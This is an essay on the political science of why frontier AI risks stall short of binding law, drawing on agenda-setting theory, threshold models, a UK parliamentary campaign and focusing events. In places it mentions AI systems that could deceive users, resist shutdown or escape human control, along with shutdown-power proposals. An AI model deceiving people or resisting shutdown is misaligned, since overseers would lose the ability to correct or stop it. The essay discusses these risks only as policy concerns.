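# What turns known AI risks into law, and what keeps them stalled

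## From awareness of a risk to a binding law

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers have heard warnings that these models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act in ways their developers can't stop (known as loss of control). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that every US state bill it covered addresses weapons and cyberattacks, and that most address loss of control. In these bills, "catastrophic" harm typically means more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

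Few people in politics can still be unaware of AI risks. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI systems. Yet at the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law. Political scientists were studying such gaps between knowing about a problem and legislating on it decades before anyone applied their work to AI.

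### Where a risk can stall

A risk goes through roughly eight steps between awareness and enforced law. An official privately comes to believe that the risk is real, then takes a public position. The issue gets onto the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. Someone writes a bill, a committee takes it up, the full chamber votes, a president or governor signs it, and an agency or prosecutor enforces it. Bills sometimes skip a step or go back one, but moving forward generally gets harder along the way. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) observes that a hearing is easier to get than a scheduled vote, and passage in one house is easier than enactment.

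LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a public bill tracker, shows 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress and 275 completed, or about one in seventy. Many of the rest were never serious candidates for passage, so the ratio understates a well-backed bill's chances.

A stall at the stage of private belief is hard to see from outside because beliefs leave no record. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI, told CNN after the November 2026 midterms that colleagues were "beginning to wake up". But senators who are concerned may not say so publicly, and those who do may find that no committee chair will take up the issue. Attention to AI has grown a great deal as measured by the number of witnesses at congressional hearings, though a hearing doesn't commit anyone to act. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2017,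 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

In September 2026, Senate talks on AI safety stalled over the text of a bill, before there was anything to vote on. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could introduce anything before the election.

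Most bills fail in committee, usually because no one acts on them. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the bills of three Congresses from 2017 to 2023. Of the House-passed bills that reached the Senate, between 56 and 61 percent got no Senate action, not even a hearing. On the Senate floor, a minority can hold up most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Among Senate bills that got past the committee stage, the share that then failed in the Senate fell from 49 to 37 percent over the period. Much of the improvement came from sponsors getting their text folded into large packages such as the annual defense bill, a route that accounted for 7 percent of these bills at the start and 18 percent at the end. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard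 Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill.

Even after a legislature passes a bill, the governor can veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047, an ambitious frontier safety bill, in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition. A signed law can still be delayed or narrowed. Colorado enacted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, postponed its main duties to mid-2026, and then cut back its scope, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Courts can also block signed laws, as federal judges have done on free-speech grounds with election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California.

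### Three streams and a policy window

In a 1984 book on the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop in three separate streams, which must be joined before policy changes much. He rejected the orderly progression from problem to solution that the list of steps suggests. He took the idea of streams from the "garbage can" model, an older account of how organisations decide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice exist independently and combine unpredictably.

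The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Attention can rise quickly after a focusing event, a sudden and harmful occurrence that officials and the public learn of at the same time, and fade just as fast. The policy stream consists of proposals, which develop far more slowly. Specialists circulate and trim them, and argue over whether they would work, what they would cost and whether elected officials would accept them. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can be joined and a proposal can pass. A policy entrepreneur is the person or group that joins them, usually after years of preparation.

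In an invented mountain state with forty ageing ski lifts, the lift engineers' association knows that the cables are wearing out. It has spent six years refining an inspection bill, and has dropped the most expensive test so that small resorts can accept the rest, but no legislator wants it. In November, voters replace the chair of the transport committee, a resort owner, with a retired firefighter. In January, a cable slips and leaves sixty skiers hanging overnight on live television. The association's lobbyist takes the draft to the new chair on Monday morning, and the state has an inspection law by April. The law needed a finished draft and a receptive chair as well as the accident. If the association had started writing in January, the legislature would have moved on to the budget before the text was ready, and if the resort owner had still been chair, the committee would have shelved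 the bill.

In Kingdon's account, a crisis generally leads to new policy only if a solution already exists when attention arrives. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, go further, suggesting that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution is available. They add that most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them. The idea also appears in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". A year later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for Congress to act before the midterms "essentially shut".

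In Kingdon's framework, the Senate in September 2026 had attention and some political will but no agreed text. That gap has since narrowed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

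How much the framework can explain is open to dispute. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within it, concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that scholars have used its metaphors loosely and given the same terms different meanings. It is easy to identify an open policy window once a law has passed. Kingdon was explaining how issues reach the agenda, and other scholars later extended his framework to final decisions. It is more useful for listing what a law needs than for predicting when one will pass.

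### Long stability, then a jump

In a 1993 study of how much policy changes over decades, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found long periods of near standstill broken by abrupt, large changes across a range of American policy areas. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen use Social Security as an example. Congress amended the pension programme substantially in 1939. Over the next eleven years, two presidents urged expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, members introduced bills (54 of them in 1941 alone) and committees in both houses reported legislation, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77 percent and extended the programme to a large new part of the population. The case fits poorly with a simple reading of Kingdon because, by the researchers' account, a policy window existed during those years,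 with proposals ready and presidents willing, and Congress still made no major change.

Limited attention is part of the explanation. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists, agencies and interest groups, who adjust policy a little at a time. Congress as a whole and the president can deal with only a few. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, argue that major change tends to come when an issue moves from the specialists to those top bodies, because the move brings in people with no stake in the old arrangement. Rising attention then draws more attention. In the late 1960s, amid riots in many cities, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled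 in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention went back to moving separately. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which rose first, since each was pushing up the others.

The rest of the explanation lies in veto points, the places where one body or a minority can stop a bill. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen express the effect in a simple equation:

R = bS − C

R is the change in policy, S is the strength of the signal reaching the institution (such as new information or a shift in opinion), b is the benefit of responding to it, and C is the cost that the institution imposes on acting. Policy responds to every signal if C is zero, but when C is high it doesn't change until bS exceeds C. The Senate has a threshold much like this. Support for a contested bill can rise from 40 senators to 59 without changing the law, and a sixtieth vote can then let the whole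 bill pass. A presidential veto raises the threshold to two thirds of both chambers.

The equation explains the wait better than the size of the jump. The researchers attribute the size to the large mobilisation needed to overcome resistance, since a coalition that has made such an effort seldom settles for a small adjustment. They compare the process to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together while the pressure between them builds.

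To test this, they measured the kurtosis of yearly changes in budgets, statutes, hearings and news coverage, and of swings in elections and the stock market. Kurtosis is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous; a normal bell curve scores 3. Elections, markets and news coverage, where few rules stand in the way of change, averaged 6.4. Policy processes such as hearings and statutes averaged 22.8, and budgets 72.4. The broad ordering fits the theory, except that hearings scored higher than statutes even though they are much easier to arrange. The researchers also warn that a few extreme values can distort the measure. The pattern is not purely American, as *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction also rises along the policy process in Belgium and Denmark.

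Researchers can describe the distribution of policy changes but, as with earthquakes, cannot predict when the next one will come. Years of hearings on frontier AI without a statute are therefore weak evidence that one will never pass, and equally weak evidence that one is near.

### What counts as binding law

Binding law here means a statute that places enforceable duties on developers. Congress, a state legislature or the EU's lawmaking bodies must have enacted it. It must require developers to do something or refrain from something, so statutes that only fund research or set up study commissions do not count. An authority must also be able to impose consequences on developers that do not comply.

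The president can issue an executive order alone, but it can compel a private company, rather than a federal agency, only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president that power. In June 2026 the White House issued an order on government testing of frontier models before release, after briefly considering a stronger form of review. CSIS describes the result as a voluntary framework. The same month the government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, which shows how far executive power can reach when other authority supports it. Such measures are easy to reverse. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI directives within days of taking office. Hashim and colleagues note that one of the December 2026 bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would "in effect" formalise the administration's existing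 approach by requiring approval before release. If the bill became law, a later president could not remove that requirement by executive order.

A voluntary accord is a promise that companies make to governments or to each other. Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to assess and manage severe risks from their models, with no legal penalty for falling short. A company policy is even less binding, since the company can rewrite it. A law may require almost the same things as an accord or a policy. Before California made safety frameworks a legal duty in 2025, several developers were already publishing these documents, which set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were generally those that stayed close to existing industry practice. A statute may therefore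 affect a company's daily conduct less than its freedom to abandon the safety practices it already follows.

### What "AI legislation" mostly contains

Counts of AI bills can make legislatures look far more active on frontier risk than they are. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They criticize the media for calling all of it "AI legislation". They sort the harms into categories that include disinformation, biased decisions, invasions of privacy, job losses, security threats and psychological damage. Frontier safety falls mainly under security threats.

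The tracking firm MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills introduced and 144 enacted in 2025, up from 634 and 99 the year before. Its review, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, found that 67 of the new laws restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Only 28 placed mandates on the private sector, and most of those covered only particular industries or uses. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which counted bills whether or not they passed, found that the most common theme was public-sector governance of AI, with 223 bills.

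Other trackers reach somewhat different totals because they define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI gets 150 by counting only acts whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", while Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University gets 159. In 2025 two states, California and New York, enacted laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These laws make up between 1 and 2 percent of the year's AI laws on any of these counts. The first half of 2026 was much the same. States enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 14 of them on companion chatbots, and Illinois was the only other state close to enacting a frontier safety law.

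## Why officials who privately accept the risk do not act on it

Legislators who have done nothing about frontier AI are in one of four positions. Some have not heard the case that it is dangerous, some have heard it and doubt it, some believe it but keep quiet, and some say openly that the risk is real but do not pass a law. The law stays the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A briefing can help a member who has never heard the argument, but it does little for one who already accepts it and fears losing a committee seat.

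### Ignorance, doubt, silence and talk

Ignorance is still common among lawmakers and their staff. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities and might escape human control. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads the group's work with the UK Parliament, recalls that lawmakers were surprised to hear that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. She also quotes an American advocate who, in December 2024, met with at least five congressional offices that did not know existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers.

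The UK government usually expresses doubt in its formal answers. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who speaks for the government in the House of Lords, wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Two months later the government stressed disagreement over timelines in its reply to a Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). This doubt may well be sincere, since experts do disagree, but a minister who was privately convinced of the risk would probably give the same answer if the government had no bill to offer.

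By September 2026 the government was speaking more plainly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that if capabilities outran the techniques for controlling them, "this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He then listed the government's response: £115 million for AI biosecurity and an incident response team, official guidance on deploying AI agents, and a cyber security bill already before Parliament. None of these measures would require frontier developers to test their models or hold back dangerous ones.

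Silent believers leave no such record, so most of what researchers know about them comes from other subjects.

### Hidden beliefs and common knowledge

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh how it will affect the outcome, how it will affect their reputation, and how uncomfortable it is to say something they do not believe. One legislator among hundreds rarely changes the outcome, so the choice is mostly between protecting a reputation and avoiding that discomfort. A backbencher who thinks AI could kill millions of people, but expects colleagues to find this ridiculous, may accept the discomfort and hide the belief.

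Kuran used the idea to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the opposition. Many citizens had hidden their hostility, so nobody knew how widespread it was until the early protests made it safer to show.

If enough people conceal a view, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold an opinion and most wrongly think the others do not. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber measured this in a 2022 survey of 6,119 Americans about climate policy. Between 66 and 80 percent supported the major policies, but on average respondents estimated that support at only 37 to 43 percent. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes report that senior congressional staff also made large errors when estimating their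 constituents' views on several policies. Nobody appears to have measured what legislators think their colleagues believe about AI, so pluralistic ignorance among them is plausible but unproven.

Correcting the error takes more than informing people one at a time. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people who will act only if others do need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a campaigner meets the twenty members of a committee separately and convinces them all. Each may still feel alone in accepting the risk. If they hear the same briefing together behind closed doors, as members of Congress did in September 2026, each knows what the others were told, but not what they thought of it. If all twenty then sign a public letter, each knows where the others stand and knows that the others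 know it too.

### A hundred legislators

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, that a group's public behaviour may reveal little about its members. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the model also applies to a legislature. In a legislature of 100, each member would have a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already have spoken about a risk before that member will speak. The threshold depends on how exposed the member feels as well as how strongly they believe, so two members with the same beliefs can have very different thresholds.

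If n(t) is the number who have spoken by round t, then

n(t+1) = the number of legislators whose threshold is n(t) or less

Suppose 100 legislators will each speak about the risk once a certain number of colleagues have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The legislator with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, and those two prompt the one with threshold 2. After 100 rounds everyone has spoken, and a reporter would describe the whole chamber as alarmed.

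If the legislator with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the legislator with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need at least two earlier speakers. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, and private beliefs might not change at all. Yet the same reporter would now describe one eccentric and 99 colleagues with no interest in the subject.

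The stalled chamber is also easy to restart. If a campaigner persuades either of the two waiting members to speak, the other follows, then the member with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 have spoken. This is the best argument for recruiting supporters one by one, even when the early results look poor.

Granovetter chose his numbers to make the point, and real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. If ten members would speak unprompted and ten more would speak after only a few others had, changing one person's threshold would make no difference. Legislators also watch some colleagues, especially party leaders and committee chairs, far more closely than others. So the model shows that silence is poor evidence of what legislators think, but not that one more speaker will usually lead the rest of a legislature to speak. It also covers only speech, and all 100 members could speak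 without anyone scheduling a vote.

### What voters reward

Legislators who accept the risk also have to consider how acting on it would affect them at an election. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines how American voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as reinforcing buildings before a disaster. The study matched spending in each county with the county's votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, to test whether the president's party gained votes where the money was spent.

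The US president's party gained votes from disaster relief spending but got no detectable reward for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The federal government spent far more on what voters rewarded. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million a year on preparedness.

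German voters also rewarded relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that the governing party's vote rose by about 7 percentage points in areas affected by the 2002 Elbe flood, after a large and fast relief effort, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election three years later. The finding that voters do not reward preparedness is less certain, because counties received so little preparedness money that a small reward could have gone undetected.

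A frontier AI law is more like disaster preparedness than disaster relief, because voters can't see the catastrophe that a senator prevented. The comparison with Healy and Malhotra's work is loose, since they studied spending and presidents, whereas a legislator can hold a signing ceremony for a statute and campaign on it. Polls also show large majorities for AI safeguards, but people can favour a policy without voting on it, and opponents of AI regulation have given legislators a more immediate reason for caution. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs (funds that can spend without limit on US elections) to unseat politicians they saw as unfriendly to AI development.

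### Surveys and votes

The most direct way to find officials who privately accept AI risk but stay silent would be to survey legislators anonymously and compare their answers with their public statements and votes. Few such surveys cover frontier AI. One of the closest is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023, after it. A majority favoured federal oversight of AI. Republican support for regulation was lower than Democratic support but grew to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

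These answers show more support for federal rules than Congress has turned into law, but the officials who gave them have no vote there. Recorded votes are also weak evidence of how many members of Congress fear a catastrophe. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but senators had many reasons for that vote, including child safety and states' rights.

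### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

The most detailed evidence on what legislators will say in public about extreme AI risk comes from ControlAI's campaign in the UK. García Martínez reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with their staff alone. The House of Commons accounted for 42 percent of the sample, the House of Lords for 35 percent, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 percent. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to as many members as it could. Two of its staff usually attended each briefing, explained the risk, and asked the member to back a short public statement.

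The statement notes that Nobel laureates and AI company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says superintelligence would compromise national security and asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. When ControlAI tested the wording, parliamentary staff and MPs predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The prediction looks like a small case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people in Parliament overestimated their colleagues' reluctance.

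García Martínez says that the campaign aimed at common knowledge from the start, and her account of its growth resembles Granovetter's model. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Support then rose steadily with the number of briefings until 40 or 50 members had signed. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some members whom the group had never contacted joined. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. These would have lowered resistance regardless of who had already signed, so the growth curve alone is not enough to separate their effect from the influence of earlier supporters.

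The only assessment from outside ControlAI comes from people with close ties to it. lgonza and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They declare the conflict of interest and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They count 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

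At that rate, 160 meetings would yield fewer than 80 signatures. Many of the 125 must therefore have signed without being persuaded in a meeting, which fits García Martínez's description of support spreading between colleagues.

The assessment sets the campaign beside eight others and places its recruitment speed "at or near the top".

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Type of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
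| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, including devolved legislatures | 16 months | Signing a statement on extinction risk and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | Backing a specific bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | Backing a referendum |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signing a parliamentary motion |

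ControlAI has gathered signatories at an impressive pace for about three full-time staff working on a subject that few MPs had considered. The rate is about 94 a year counting from December 2024, as lgonza does, or about 75 counting from September, when García Martínez says the briefings began. The Big Ask campaign was faster than either rate, but it had far more staff and an easier request. It signed up 64 percent of the Commons and ended in the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI's Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons.

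All the figures on ControlAI's recruitment come from the campaign itself, but selection bias is a bigger problem. Members who accept a meeting about AI extinction risk are probably more curious or more worried than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5 percent figure cannot be applied to Parliament as a whole. Nor did anyone record what members believed before and after a briefing. Some signatories may have learned of the risk in the meeting, and others may have held the view for years and been waiting for others to join them. For Labour members, signing was also less politically risky than the word "extinction" suggests, because their party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models.

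### What Parliament did next

Signatories soon began raising the subject in Parliament, mostly in settings where nobody had to vote. In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In the Lords on January 8, 2026, one peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in the UK (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened another Lords debate, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support.

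In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with ControlAI's help. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment, NC12, as a "kill switch". Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Its text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed ministers to give themselves the power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, in an emergency. A minister using the power would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have had seven days to report to Parliament. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary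 equipment and rehearse shutdowns, and refusing would have been a crime.

The Commons debated NC12 on June 16 with many other amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records votes on three of them, all of which the government won comfortably. NC12 was not one of the three, so no MP had to take a recorded position on it before the bill passed the Commons. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the UK's protections, along with mandatory incident reporting and a statutory right of access to models.

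Sobel tried again on September 8 with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make it a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, to develop AI that could override human authorities enough to seriously damage national security. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. He introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills introduced this way very rarely pass, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

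*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. Kuran's account would predict many signatures from people with no promotion left to lose, though former ministers may also know more about security. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, while *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

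Neither the amendment nor the bill had become law by early December 2026, partly because the campaign recruited people who do not control the timetable. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Ministers were therefore hearing arguments from the companies and their allies more often than ControlAI's, though this does not show that lobbying changed any decision, since meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

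Ministers also have a reason for inaction that they can state openly. On December 7, after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). An official can believe this and still fully accept the risk. Common knowledge among British MPs would not resolve this concern, because it is governments that are waiting for one another to act. Reynolds could still be wrong about losing access. California and New York, both smaller markets than the UK by population, passed frontier AI laws in 2025 and kept access to the models, although those laws demanded far less than Sobel's ban.

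## What counts as a focusing event and what it changes

A government that accepts a risk but waits for other countries to act, as the UK's does on frontier AI, may stop waiting after an accident. Kingdon called such an accident a focusing event, but he used the term loosely, to include symbols that catch on and even a policymaker's personal experience as well as disasters. Under that definition, almost anything that came before a law could later be mistaken for its cause.

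The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" in *After Disaster* (1997) so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls his definition the "gold-standard" in the study of disaster policy, though Birkland is a co-author.

### Birkland's five conditions

A focusing event must be sudden. An earthquake or a plane crash comes without warning and a hurricane with a few days' notice, which leaves little time to deal with the problem quietly beforehand. Suddenness also affects blame, because officials can attribute the harm to chance instead of their own neglect if they can present it as unforeseeable.

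A focusing event must also be uncommon. Road accidents kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, but hardly any single accident gets attention from Congress, while one airliner crash can lead to hearings within weeks.

A focusing event must do harm or reveal that harm is possible in the future. An event that hurts nobody can therefore qualify if it makes a later catastrophe believable, which is roughly what people in AI policy mean by a "warning shot".

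The actual or possible harm must be concentrated in a particular place or "community of interest", such as fishing towns on a coast hit by an oil spill. People there know they are victims and can press their representatives to act.

Finally, officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. A company or agency that finds out weeks earlier can prepare an explanation or keep the matter quiet. When everyone sees the same pictures on the same evening, the event also becomes common knowledge, meaning that people know others have seen it too.

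Birkland called an event that meets these conditions a "potential" focusing event, because nobody can predict how much attention it will attract or whether government will respond. The word also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers counted only disasters that led to laws as focusing events, the claim that focusing events lead to laws would be true by definition.

Many potential focusing events change little. Most disasters briefly draw more critical attention from journalists and politicians, but the agenda changes only when government starts to consider how to respond to the failure the disaster exposed. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of similar events builds up. Even heavy attention may not lead to legislation. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate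 the news but produce little law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland tested his ideas on four kinds of event in the United States. He examined news coverage, congressional hearings and the testimony at them to see whether the agenda changed after an event. In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, he reported that events could change which issues dominated a policy area. Interest groups then tried to expand or contain the discussion. The result varied with the kind of event and who was already organised.

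After each earthquake, a community of seismologists and engineers could explain why buildings had fallen and what a better building code would require. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and discussion after them centred on relief. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977, in response to concerns raised by large earthquakes in Alaska and California. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) records that Congress did not pass a windstorm programme, modelled on the earthquake one, until 2004.

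Environmentalists and the oil industry were both organised on the issue of oil spills, and the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock between them in Congress. Nuclear power also had organised opponents and defenders, but the harm from an American accident was harder to see. When a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, little radiation escaped. Opponents could point to the melted core, and the industry to the containment building that had held.

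An organised group can act as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur by telling reporters what went wrong, finding witnesses for a hearing and supplying a draft law. Birkland's conditions for policy change after a disaster include advocacy groups, existing policy ideas, media attention and wide public concern.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisation, because it covers four kinds of event in one country, earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways, and a disaster can itself cause a group to form. But on this evidence, a frontier AI accident would resemble an oil spill more than a hurricane. Campaigners and companies are organised, so an accident would quickly attract both people offering explanations and bills and people disputing them.

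### Laws that prevent little

A law passed after a disaster may do little to prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues warn that new legislation does not prove that officials have learned from the event, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. They distinguish instrumental learning, in which officials adjust the tools of a policy, from social learning, in which officials rethink what caused the problem.

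One rough check on whether lawmakers learned from an event is whether an investigation came before the law and shaped it. In November 2002, President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security two days before he signed the one creating the 9/11 Commission, so anything Congress had learned by then came from other sources.

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looked for learning in federal policy on mitigation, which means measures taken before a disaster to reduce the damage, such as better building codes. The Stafford Act of 1988 gave states mitigation money equal to 10 percent of certain federal repair spending after a disaster, so communities could get this help only after a disaster had struck. States also had to write mitigation plans, but these often had little to do with the projects that received the money. By mid-1996, mitigation spending under the programme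 came to less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief.

After floods in the Midwest in 1993, Congress raised the share to 15 percent but still paid the money only after a disaster. In 2000, twelve years after the original act, it created a fund that communities could use before a disaster, but later budget cuts weakened the fund. Birkland concludes that the idea of mitigation had entered the law but officials' behaviour had not changed. His explanation, that politicians gain far more from relief than from prevention, fits Healy and Malhotra's findings on voters.

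A prevention programme that no statute required was even easier to end. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from the February 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had initiated it and Congress had never required it.

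### When the Olympics crowd out a disaster

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

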